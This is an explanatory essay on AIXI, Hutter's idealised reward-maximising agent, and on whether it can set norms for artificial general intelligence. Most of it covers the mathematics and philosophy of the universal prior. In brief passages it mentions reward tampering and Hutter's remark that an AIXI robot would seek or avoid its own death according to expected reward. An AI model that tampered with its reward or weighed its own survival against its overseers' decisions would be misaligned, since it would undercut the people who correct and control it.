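# Can AIXI, the universal reinforcement learner, ground how an artificial general intelligence ought to behave?

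## What is AIXI, and how does it choose what to do?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an intelligent agent, introduced by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. The agent starts out knowing nothing about its world. It considers every world that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs, drops those that its experience contradicts, and takes the action that would earn the most reward on average across the rest. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, so AIXI describes what general intelligence might amount to with unlimited time and memory, rather than how to build it. That makes it a natural candidate for a standard of how an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to handle roughly the range of tasks that people can, ought to behave.

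AIXI combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory describes how an agent should plan when it knows the odds that govern its world. The second theory is Ray Solomonoff's, proposed in 1964, which gives a general way to predict the next symbol of a sequence when the process producing it is unknown. In the founding paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter replaced the known odds with Solomonoff's weighting. He called the result AIξ, where the Greek letter xi stands for that weighting. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) presents the theory at length. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter credits the 2008 doctoral thesis of Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, with working out the philosophical setting and studying a measure of intelligence based on the theory. *An Introduction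 to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) explains the theory for students and adds two decades of later results. The model is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter and Legg, takes AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence.

### The loop of actions and percepts

The model divides everything into an agent and an environment, which take turns. In cycle $k$, the agent performs an action $a_k$, such as moving a limb. The environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. When choosing an action, the agent can use the whole history, meaning all actions and percepts so far. The next percept can depend on that history and the action just chosen.

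In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer, joined by a pair of tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read, so they interact only through actions and percepts.

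So far, either machine could be the agent. Reward distinguishes them, because the agent's task is to maximize the sum of its rewards and the environment has no task. Rewards can be very sparse. In chess, the environment might send +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 after every other move.

AIXI assumes only that some computable process, possibly a random one, generates its percepts. Much of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from rewards, relies on stronger assumptions: that the latest observation sums up everything relevant about the past, that the rules of the world stay fixed, or that the agent can always recover from a mistake.

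Hutter also has in mind an agent that lives for around $2^{32}$ (four billion) cycles, with some $2^{65536}$ possible combinations of action and percept in each cycle. It cannot try everything and will hardly ever meet exactly the same situation twice, so it has to generalise from what it has seen. Weighting the possible worlds allows it to do this.

### Weighing worlds by program length

The weighting requires choosing a universal Turing machine $U$, a machine that can run any program. This is in effect a choice of programming language. A program $q$ with a length of $\ell(q)$ bits gets weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a ten-bit program has weight 1/1024, and each further bit halves the weight.

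The rule has a simple reading in terms of coin flips, which comes from Solomonoff's original setting, where the predictor only watches and never acts. Imagine filling the machine's input tape by tossing a fair coin. The chance that the first ten tosses spell out one particular ten-bit program is $2^{-10}$, which is exactly that program's weight. The chance that the machine's output begins with some string $x$ is the sum of the weights of all the programs that produce such an output:

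$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$, and the sum leaves out programs with useless padding at the end. A string of a million ones gets a comparatively large share, because a short program can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, so its share is close to $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. The length of the shortest program for $x$ is called the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, or $K(x)$. Since the sum includes that program, $\xi(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(x)}$. $\xi(x)$ is usually not far above this bound, because short programs dominate the sum, as *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) notes.

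Learning then needs no separate mechanism. Programs that don't match the history drop out, and the rest keep their relative weights. Dividing each remaining weight by their total turns the weights into probabilities. A program that matches the history for a thousand cycles and then does something bizarre stays in for those thousand cycles, but it generally has a lower weight from the start because it needs extra bits to specify when to switch and to what.

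Although the programs are deterministic, the scheme also covers worlds with real randomness. A world with coin tosses is equivalent to a set of deterministic worlds, one for each sequence of outcomes, with the weight divided among them. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses a version with probabilistic hypotheses, in which the agent's belief is their weighted sum. The paper also discusses programs that stop producing output partway through. No algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so the weights given to the possible next percepts can add up to less than one. Such a weighting is called a semimeasure.

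AIXI's definition requires only that the rule assign a weight to every computable world, whether or not simplicity deserves this much trust.

### Planning by expectimax

Suppose for a moment that the agent does know the odds, and write $\mu(e \mid h, a)$ for the probability of percept $e$ after history $h$ and action $a$. Then it can find the best plan by working backwards from the last cycle. Let $V(h)$ be the expected total of the remaining rewards after history $h$, provided that the agent acts as well as possible from there on. After the final cycle, $V$ is zero. Before that,

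$$V(h) = \max_a \sum_e \mu(e \mid h, a)\,\bigl[\,r(e) + V(hae)\,\bigr]$$

where $r(e)$ is the reward contained in the percept and $hae$ is the history extended by one cycle. For each action, the agent averages over the percepts that might follow, counting the immediate reward plus the value of the situation that it would then be in. It takes the action with the highest average. Applying the rule over and over gives a tree in which a maximum over actions alternates with an average over percepts, and this is what "expectimax" refers to. Chess programs use a close relative, minimax, which alternates the player's best move with the opponent's best reply.

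The maxima and averages alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses its next action. The second maximum therefore belongs inside the first average. An agent that took all the maxima first would commit to a fixed list of actions and could not react to what it learned.

How far ahead an agent looks also affects how it acts. Hutter gives the example of an environment that is a series of chess games, with a reward of 1 for each win and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises only its next reward will play terribly, because almost every move earns 0, whether it is good or bad. An agent that looks far past the end of a single game will try to win as many games as it can, as quickly as it can.

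All of this was standard decision theory before AIXI. Hutter replaced $\mu$, which a real agent never has, with the universal weighting.

### The formula

In the notation of Hutter's 2012 survey, the whole definition fits on one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \bigl[\,r_k + \cdots + r_m\,\bigr] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

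In cycle $k$, AIXI takes the action that leads to the largest average total reward up to cycle $m$, assuming it makes the best choice at each later step. In this average, each possible future counts according to the combined weight of the programs that would produce it.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The term $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of one program $q$. The sum in front of it adds the weights of all programs that make $U$ output the percepts $o_1 r_1$ to $o_m r_m$ when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ as input. These actions and percepts cover both the actual past and one imagined future. The sum excludes any program that gets the past wrong, and this exclusion is the only way AIXI learns.

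The square brackets contain the rewards from now until cycle $m$. The formula omits earlier rewards because no choice can change them. The alternating sums and maxima of expectimax appear to the left of the brackets, in chronological order. The first operation is an "arg max" because AIXI outputs the best action, not its value.

The formula doesn't divide by the total weight of the surviving programs, so its weighted sums are not strictly expected values. Dividing would scale the score of every available action by the same factor, so AIXI would still choose the same action.

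The program $q$ takes actions as inputs, so it does not have to generate or predict them. It returns percepts for any sequence of actions, including sequences the agent will never carry out, and the agent needs these percepts to compare its options. The only restriction is that a percept cannot depend on actions from later cycles.

Each program takes the agent's actions as free inputs and prints only the percepts, so pressing a button leaves the programs' weights alone, and only the percept that follows can change them. If programs had to print the actions too, their length would include a description of the agent's own behaviour. Merely considering a button press would then shift weight towards worlds whose programs could print that press with little code, before the button had done anything. Wyeth and Hutter write $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ for the probability of the percepts when the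 agent takes those actions, with the double bar showing that the actions themselves have no probability attached. Hutter mentioned one alternative that he had not been able to rule out, which gives actions a universal probability as well and then conditions on them.

### An example with two buttons

As a toy example, suppose that only two worlds are possible, rather than the infinitely many in the full model. World 1 has a 2-bit program and world 2 has a 4-bit program, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. Dividing each weight by their total, 5/16, gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

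The agent has two buttons. Button A pays 0.5 in both worlds. Button B pays 0 in world 1 and 1 in world 2.

If the agent's lifetime is one cycle, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so it presses A. The undivided weights in the formula give about 0.156 for A and 0.0625 for B. The ratio is the same, so the agent still presses A.

With two cycles, the agent can learn which world it is in by pressing B first. With probability 0.2, B gives a reward of 1, the agent presses it again, and the total is 2. With probability 0.8, B gives nothing, the agent switches to A, and the total is 0.5. The expected total is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. Pressing A twice gives 1.0 for certain, so pressing A is still better.

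Now let the lifetime be $m$ cycles. An agent that never tries B collects $0.5m$. An agent that tries B first and then sticks with the better button can expect

$$0.2 \times m + 0.8 \times 0.5\,(m-1) = 0.6m - 0.4$$

The second figure exceeds the first when $0.1m > 0.4$, that is, when $m$ is greater than 4.

| Lifetime $m$ | Never try B | Try B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
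| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 59.6 |

If the agent is going to try B, it should do so immediately. Pressing A first and B second is worth $0.6m - 0.5$, which is 0.1 less than pressing B first, because the agent has one fewer cycle to use what it learns.

AIXI explores without being programmed to be curious, because planning ahead with uncertain beliefs makes some information worth giving up immediate reward for. Genewein and colleagues stress that this differs from the common engineering fix of adding a bonus for novelty. A third button that flashed random colours but gave no reward would always be novel, yet AIXI would leave it alone. Exploration also stops by itself, in the example after a single press of B resolves the uncertainty.

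The threshold of 4 follows from the program lengths. Compared with always pressing A, trying B loses 0.5 reward once if world 1 is real and gains 0.5 in each of the $m$ cycles if world 2 is real. The expected loss equals the expected gain when $m$ is the ratio of the weights, here 1/4 divided by 1/16. If the program for world 2 is $d$ bits longer than the program for world 1, AIXI tries B only when $m$ is greater than $2^d$. A one-bit gap requires a lifetime of more than 2 cycles, and a twenty-bit gap requires more than a million. With $m = 3$, which is below the threshold, AIXI presses A three times in world 2 and collects 1.5 instead of the 3 it would get from B.

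### The horizon

The agent's behaviour in the example depended on $m$, which the model does not determine, so someone has to choose it. In the 2003 article, Hutter called this choice the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model. The reference machine $U$ also has to be chosen, but he expected that choice to matter only slightly.

If the designers know how long the agent will run, they can set $m$ to that number, but usually they do not. A common alternative is to sum rewards over all future cycles but discount them, multiplying the reward in cycle $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The designers still have to choose a time scale, because $\gamma$ sets one of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ cycles. In the two-button example, the agent tries B when $\gamma$ is above 0.75, which corresponds to a time scale of more than 4 cycles, the same threshold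 as before.

Hutter also considered a horizon that grows with the agent's age, noting that people seldom plan further ahead than about as many years as they have already lived. He thought this might work in practice but was uneasy about building in such a limit. He preferred to discount cycle $k$ by $2^{-K(k)}$, which makes the effective horizon grow faster than any computable function.

Setting the horizon to infinity can leave an agent with no reward at all, even though it looks like the simplest solution. In another of Hutter's environments, $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work earn $l$ consecutive days of holiday, and only holidays carry reward. An agent with 110 days to live does best to work for 10 days and then take the remaining 100 off, for a total reward of 100. Alternating 2 days of work with 4 days of holiday would bring in only about 73. The longer the lifetime, the longer the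 agent should work before its holiday. An agent with no final day can always do better by working a little longer first, so it puts off the holiday forever and gets nothing. Even an agent that knew the rules perfectly from the start would do this.

In 2003, Hutter was unsure whether the choice of horizon would prove a marginal detail, as long as the horizon was large and simple to describe, or a central problem for any planning system. More than two decades later, Genewein and colleagues write that the trade-off between near and distant rewards has no unique optimal solution for tasks without a fixed length, and the designer still has to pick a discounting scheme.

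## In what sense could AIXI tell an AGI how it ought to behave?

The formula defines what AIXI does, but it doesn't establish that an AGI ought to behave the same way. People who treat AIXI as a standard can mean any of four things.

The most modest claim is that AIXI is the standard of instrumental rationality. An instrumental norm is a rule about how to pursue given ends well. For example, "Leave at ten if you want to reach the airport by noon" applies only to someone with that goal. On this reading, an AGI that wants reward and does not know which world it is in ought to choose as AIXI would. Hutter calls AIXI rational in the sense that it tries to maximise its long-term reward.

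AIXI can also serve as a standard for intelligence, with other agents ranked by how close they come to its performance. Such a ranking does not by itself imply that an agent ought to come closer to that performance.

Third, AIXI can serve as a target for engineers. Hutter ends his 2012 survey by calling AIXI a "gold standard" that practical general-purpose programs should aim for. This is advice to the people who design such programs, and it assumes that they want a generally intelligent agent.

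Hutter does not make the most ambitious claim, that AIXI tells an AGI what to pursue. That would be a substantive norm, a rule about which ends are worth having or which acts are right. He describes his theory as concerned with agents "doing the right thing", but "right" there means effective. In the same survey he asks whether pure reward maximisers would be egoists, psychopaths, killers or friendly, and leaves the answer open. The question would make no sense if good behaviour simply meant behaving like AIXI.

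### The argument, premise by premise

A definition becomes a norm for AGI only with the help of an argument. The strongest one has four premises:

1. An agent that does not know its world ought to weight the possible worlds by the universal prior.
2. Given those beliefs, it ought to follow the policy with the highest expected total reward.
3. The reward signal carries everything that matters about how things turn out.
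4. An agent that cannot match this ideal ought to come as close to it as it can.

If all four are true, an AGI ought to approximate AIXI as closely as its hardware allows. Each has some support. The universal prior rules out no computable world in advance. Decision theory normally recommends maximising the expected total when the odds are known. Reward can represent anything from a won chess game to a teacher's approval. People are often guided by ideals they cannot reach, as when a navigator with poor instruments still tries to estimate the ship's true position.

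The argument needs the premise about reward to establish an unconditional obligation, because the other premises support only the claim that an AGI that seeks reward ought to seek it in AIXI's way.

The main objections to AIXI apply to different parts of this argument. Program lengths depend on the reference machine, and the world may not favour short programs on any machine, which counts against starting from the universal prior. An agent with an unlucky prior may also decline the experiment that would correct it, so it is doubtful that maximising expected reward under that prior leads to good action. AIXI's formula keeps the agent outside its environment, but a real AGI would be part of the world it reasons about, which causes problems for both belief and choice. Reward tampering and the difficulty of expressing human values as numbers count against using reward to represent what matters.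 No computer can run AIXI, which matters for the premise about approximation because a close approximation could behave worse than an agent built on other principles.

### What the coherence theorems guarantee

The usual defence of maximising an expected total relies on coherence theorems, which are proofs that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it maximises the expected value of some quantity.

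John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in the 1940s. Their agent chooses between lotteries with known odds, and its preferences meet four conditions. It can compare any two lotteries. Its preferences do not run in circles. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. And if it prefers lottery $L$ to lottery $M$, it still does after someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Such an agent has a utility function $u$ over outcomes for which

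$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_x L(x)\,u(x) \;\ge\; \sum_x M(x)\,u(x)$$

where $L \succsim M$ means that the agent likes $L$ at least as much as $M$, and $L(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ under $L$. The choice of zero and unit for $u$ is free, as it is for temperature.

The conditions have normative force because agents that break them can end up worse off through their own choices. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and who will pay a cent for each swap to a preferred drink, can pay three cents and end up with the original drink.

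Leonard Savage removed the assumption of known odds in 1954. His agent ranks acts, each of which has a consequence in every possible state of the world. Savage used consistency conditions on that ranking to derive a probability for each set of states and a utility for each consequence.

These results are good support for the idea that a rational agent has *some* probabilities and *some* utilities, but they are far from justifying AIXI. Savage's conditions don't favour short programs. Someone who is almost certain that the sun will not rise tomorrow, and bets accordingly, can satisfy all of them.

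Hutter treats this gap as a point in AIXI's favour, noting that the principle of expected utility leaves the choice of prior open, whereas AIXI is "completely and essentially uniquely defined". That is true, but a theorem that leaves the prior open cannot justify AIXI's choice of one. Hutter also reports work on an axiomatic characterisation of the theory. Any axioms strong enough to single out the universal prior would have to contain a preference for short programs, and the argument would then be about whether to accept those axioms.

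The theorems do not produce a sum of rewards either. In both, the agent already has preferences, and utility summarises them. AIXI instead receives rewards from outside and is defined to maximise their total. People's preferences need not depend on such a total. Many would choose a life that begins badly and ends well over one with the same good and bad years in reverse order, and this preference can be consistent.

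The theorems do even less to ensure that an agent's goals are good, because an agent that always prefers more suffering to less can be as coherent as a kind one.

Even the step to probabilities has critics. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that decision theorists agree on little beyond avoiding dominated options. An option is dominated if another does at least as well in every possible state and better in at least one. Maximising expected welfare is one reasonable rule for choosing among the remaining options. Another is maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case. A third is minimax regret, which compares each option with the best choice in each state and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

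In the two-button example, what the agent does depends on its decision rule. An agent that maximises expected reward tries the risky button, B, only if it has more than 4 cycles to live. A maximin agent never tries B, however long it lives, because always pressing A guarantees $0.5m$ over $m$ cycles and trying B could reduce its reward by 0.5. An agent that minimises its largest regret, and is not allowed to randomise, tries B if it has at least 2 cycles to live, because it can lose at most 0.5 by trying B but could lose $0.5m$ by never trying it.

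Savage's later conditions exclude both rival rules, so anyone who finds either rule reasonable has to reject one of the conditions. Dominitz and Manski mention that Savage himself had proposed minimax regret in a 1951 review of a book by the statistician Abraham Wald.

AIXI's defenders can reasonably reply that, at least in AIXI's own setting, an agent needs to weight the possible worlds somehow. When every computable world is possible, maximin gives no guidance, because in some of those worlds reward is zero whatever the agent does. Minimax regret is hardly more useful, because for any first action there is a world where that action rules out all future reward and a different one would have secured the maximum. Every fixed plan therefore has the same largest regret.

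Dominitz and Manski would object to starting with every computable possibility, as AIXI does, and relying on weights and experience to sort them. They locate intelligence in the ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities, small enough to reflect credible information but large enough to avoid assuming things nobody knows. The disagreement is over where judgement should enter, which the coherence theorems do not settle.

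### The measure that AIXI tops

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the yardstick precise. They collected definitions of intelligence, mostly from psychologists, and distilled them into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned each part of the sentence into mathematics. The universal intelligence of an agent with policy $\pi$ is

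$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is the policy's value, or expected total reward, in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The set $E$ contains every computable environment whose total reward can never exceed 1. Legg and Hutter imposed that limit to avoid choosing a discount rate, since each rate would have given a different measure.

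In the two-button example, now with a lifetime of 3 cycles, all rewards are divided by 3 to stay within the limit, and program weights of 1/4 and 1/16 replace the complexities. AIXI presses A throughout and earns 0.5 in each world, so it scores 0.5/4 + 0.5/16, or about 0.156. An agent that always presses B earns 0 in world 1 and 1 in world 2, so it scores only 0.0625, despite earning twice as much as AIXI in world 2.

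So AIXI has the best weighted total, although specialists can beat it in particular worlds. Genewein and colleagues likewise describe it as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. The result follows because the weighted sum of a policy's values in separate environments equals its value in the weighted mixture of those environments, and AIXI is by definition the agent that maximises value in the mixture. Strictly, the result holds for a version of AIXI that does not discount and faces only environments in $E$.

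The top score is therefore no independent evidence that AIXI is ideal. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. Independent support has to come from the psychologists' definitions and the steps from those definitions to the formula. Dominitz and Manski welcome the emphasis on a wide range of environments but reject the step that gives simple environments more weight. Later work proved that the formula's ranking of agents also depends on the reference machine.

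Some of the rankings are odd. Legg acknowledged that a program able to learn only endless runs of zeros or endless runs of ones would outscore Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. This is because such sequences have much shorter programs than chess does.

Legg and Hutter judge a choice by the evidence available at the time, and a fair instrumental norm cannot require more than that. In their example, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" You keep the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. After twelve rounds, "yes" is obviously the best answer. Unknown to you, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. Someone not smart enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer.

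Nobody can compute the score exactly. *Universal Intelligence* argues that a definition need not also be a test. For example, mathematicians define a random infinite sequence as one without significant regularities, although no one can check for every regularity. Building a usable test from the definition is harder. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the true score in the limit.

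### A target for real designs?

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the Legg-Hutter score to place AGI, superintelligence and AIXI on one scale, though they say they do not apply it literally. They also say that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for systems meant to be useful in this one, since almost all of those worlds are of no interest to anybody.

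One answer would be to count only tasks of current or future human interest. Genewein and colleagues warn that strictly limiting the tasks this way would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. Someone would also have to decide what is of human interest, so the measure would include a judgement about what matters. Genewein and colleagues also consider a softer answer, choosing a reference machine on which the relevant worlds have short programs. They suggest that in practice this may amount to training a general predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible.

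As a target for engineers, AIXI gives a direction but little detail. The Google DeepMind team compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a modern engine, and concedes that the theory has not been the main driver of recent progress. From it, they draw the practical advice to train a very broad predictor and add explicit planning on top, but this advice does not specify what the system should plan for.

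### Can intelligence choose its own ends?

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that moral writers slide from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. The theorem that AIXI maximises expected reward under the universal prior is a statement about what is, and no further theorem of that sort will show that anyone ought to maximise expected reward. That conclusion needs the normative premise that reward captures what matters, which has to come from outside the mathematics.

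Hutter's example of a robot with an AIXI brain illustrates this. He suggests that its reward should combine its "well-being", such as its battery level, with rewards and punishments from teachers. That "should" is Hutter's judgement as a designer, and AIXI would maximise a different combination if given one. Even the robot's survival would depend on expected reward. Hutter expects that it would probably kill itself if its upbringing led it to believe that death brings maximal reward forever, and would probably avoid death if it believed that death brings minimal reward forever.

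The Legg-Hutter measure is neutral in the same way, since it covers every computable pattern of reward. If a world that rewards an agent for curing patients is changed to reward harming them instead, its program becomes only slightly longer, so skill at harming counts for nearly as much as skill at curing. A high score shows that an agent could do many things, both good and bad.

In 2012, Nick Bostrom named the general idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. AIXI is a very clear illustration because its formula stays the same whatever earns the reward. However, it only illustrates what is possible in principle, and doesn't show which goals a real training process would tend to produce. Legg took a similar view of power, which he thought amplifies intention and is neither good nor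 evil in itself.

Some philosophers think intelligence does constrain ends. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. His preferences can be consistent and his planning flawless, yet Parfit held that he is irrational, because the day of the week gives him no reason to care less. If some ends are irrational in this way, a sufficiently intelligent being might recognize this and give them up. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a related objection to arguments that AI threatens human survival. They argue that orthogonality is plausible for skill at reaching given goals. But they think the claim that machines will surpass people relies on a broader, general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them.

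Bostrom anticipated part of this. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he allowed that an agent could have a great deal of it while lacking what deserves to be called full rationality. That lack would not make the agent any less dangerous.

AIXI could learn a great deal about ethics if that helped it predict its teachers' rewards. But knowing what its teachers think is right would affect its choices only by changing the reward it expects. AIXI never considers whether the reward is worth having. If real intelligence includes considering that, as the reply from Parfit's side suggests, then AIXI lacks part of intelligence, and its place at the top of the scale is in doubt. The objection doesn't support the idea that AIXI could tell an AGI what to pursue.

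Cole Wyeth, who worked on both the 2025 paper with Hutter and the Google DeepMind report, defends AIXI without making that claim. He wants researchers to adopt it as a common framework for the theory of agents, and thinks many of the standard criticisms are roughly correct but too informal to show exactly where the model fails. He regards reward-seeking as a product of the time when Hutter devised AIXI, and thinks a broad class of utility functions could replace the reward. He considers choosing one that matches human values to be more or less the whole alignment problem, that of getting AI systems to want what people want them to want. He says AIXI "does not solve it" but "does 'modularize' it to some extent".

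Modularising the problem means separating what an agent should value from how it should learn and plan, so that people can work on each part independently. This is useful only if the two parts can be separated. Wyeth himself sees the main difficulty as expressing human values in the terms the agent uses to represent its world. AIXI represents its world with whatever programs fit its history, so a designer who wants to specify "human welfare" has to find it inside programs that nobody designed to represent it.

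## Is the universal prior the right place for belief to start?

Savage's theorem requires a person's probabilities to be coherent but leaves open where they should start. Hutter held that Solomonoff's universal prior settles this old question. If he is right, an AGI that doesn't yet know its world ought to begin with that prior, whatever it later does with its beliefs. To test the claim on its own, suppose the agent only watches. It receives a stream of bits and, before each one, states the probability that it will be 1.

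### The case for the prior

The universal prior combines Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the observations with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest one.

Epicurus's rule matters because a hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays there, whatever the evidence. Some priors that seem reasonable break the rule. A statistician might treat the bits as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and consider every bias equally likely. After a thousand ones in a row, the statistician should assign a probability of only about 0.001 to the next million bits all being ones, and zero to ones forever. Likewise, no number of black ravens could convince this statistician that all ravens are black. Under the universal prior, "ones forever" has a short program and so a positive weight, and its probability approaches 1 as the ones continue. In *On the Foundations of Universal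 Sequence Prediction*, Hutter makes the philosophical case for the prior and counts this ability to confirm general laws among its advantages.

The main mathematical argument rests on a property called dominance. Let $\mu$ be any computable predictor, and let $w$ be its weight in the universal mixture $\xi$. Since $\mu$ contributes one term to a sum with no negative terms,

$$\xi(x) \ge w\,\mu(x)$$

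for any data $x$. This limits how badly the mixture can predict. Score each prediction by $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the bit that actually came. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs one bit and 1/4 costs two. The scores add up to $-\log_2 \xi(x)$, so the mixture's total cost exceeds that of $\mu$ by at most $\log_2(1/w)$. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, stresses that this limit holds for every sequence and never grows.

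For example, a rival with a weight of 1/1024 can never get more than 10 bits ahead of the mixture. If the rival always predicts 1 with certainty, and only ones arrive, the rival loses nothing, so the mixture loses at most 10 bits in total. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives 1 a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most ten times.

Solomonoff's convergence theorem, published in 1978, extends the result to worlds with real randomness. Suppose that a computable process $\mu$ generates the bits, and that its shortest program has length $K(\mu)$. Then

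$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\Bigl[\bigl(\xi(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\Bigr] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before time $t$. The bracket contains the squared gap between the predicted probability of a 1 and the true one. The theorem limits the expected total of these gaps over an endless future.

If the true process has a program of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of predictions off by at least that much is below 35,000, however long the stream runs. In a stream of a billion bits, that is fewer than one in 28,000. The predictor only has to assume that the process is computable.

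### What if two people choose different languages?

The bound depends on $K(\mu)$, and program lengths depend on the reference machine. The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x$$

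The proof uses the fact that a program for $V$ also runs on $U$ if a fixed-length interpreter for $V$ comes first. The same argument works with $U$ and $V$ swapped.

The theorem puts no limit on how large $c$ can be. Suppose only two hypotheses are possible: ones forever, or ten ones followed by zeros forever. Two people using different machines see ten ones.

| | Machine $U$ | Machine $V$ |
|---|---|---|
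| Program for "ones forever" | 3 bits | 13 bits |
| Program for "ten ones, then zeros" | 13 bits | 3 bits |
| Probability that the next bit is 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Both people have seen the same evidence and follow Solomonoff's rule, yet they are almost certain of opposite things. If the eleventh bit is 1, the user of $V$ loses about 10 bits and then agrees with the user of $U$. But a machine could also have short programs that switch at the twentieth bit, the thirtieth and so on. If $c$ is 1,000, the bound allows around a thousand predictions that favour the wrong bit.

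$U$ and $V$ each take a long program to describe on the other, so the objection that $V$ is contrived because its short program describes a strange rule depends on starting from $U$. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem for ordinary language in 1955. He defined "grue" to apply to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. "Grue" seems complicated to an English speaker because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

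Sterkenburg points out that the invariance theorem's guarantee depends on the order of the choices. For any two fixed machines, the complexities per bit converge as the data get longer, but someone who picks the machines after seeing the data can make the gap any size. He also notes that for any two universal predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree. These sequences are exceptional, because both predictors converge on the truth with probability 1 when a computable process generates the data.

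Solomonoff spent years looking for an objective machine. He eventually gave up and came to regard the choice of machine as an unavoidable, subjective way of putting in prior information, according to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016). In 2010, the physicist Markus Müller tried to define a version of the prior that did not depend on a machine, and concluded that nobody could remove the dependence completely.

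### Does the theorem justify Occam's razor?

Even if we agree on a single machine, we can still question what the convergence theorem proves. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi's standard textbook presents it as a proof that compression is almost always the best strategy for prediction. Sterkenburg reconstructs the reasoning as follows: Solomonoff's predictors favour simple continuations of the data, and they are reliable in essentially every case, so favouring simplicity leads to the truth.

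He argues from a 2013 result by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter that this gives Occam's razor no support. The result concerns mixtures of all effective hypotheses, meaning those whose probabilities a program can at least approach from below. If a computable rule gives every such hypothesis a positive weight, and the weights add up to no more than 1, the resulting mixture is exactly the universal prior for some reference machine. Every universal prior is also a mixture of this kind.

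Someone could therefore give the largest weights to a million intricate hypotheses and still have a universal prior. The preference for simplicity is then only a preference for hypotheses that have short programs on the chosen machine. All these predictors do share the assumption that an effective process generates the data. The phrase "in essentially every case" relies on the same assumption, because the theorem covers only effective processes. The argument is therefore circular, since it shows only that predictors that assume an effective process are reliable if the process is effective. Any Bayesian predictor has a similar guarantee for the hypotheses it starts with.

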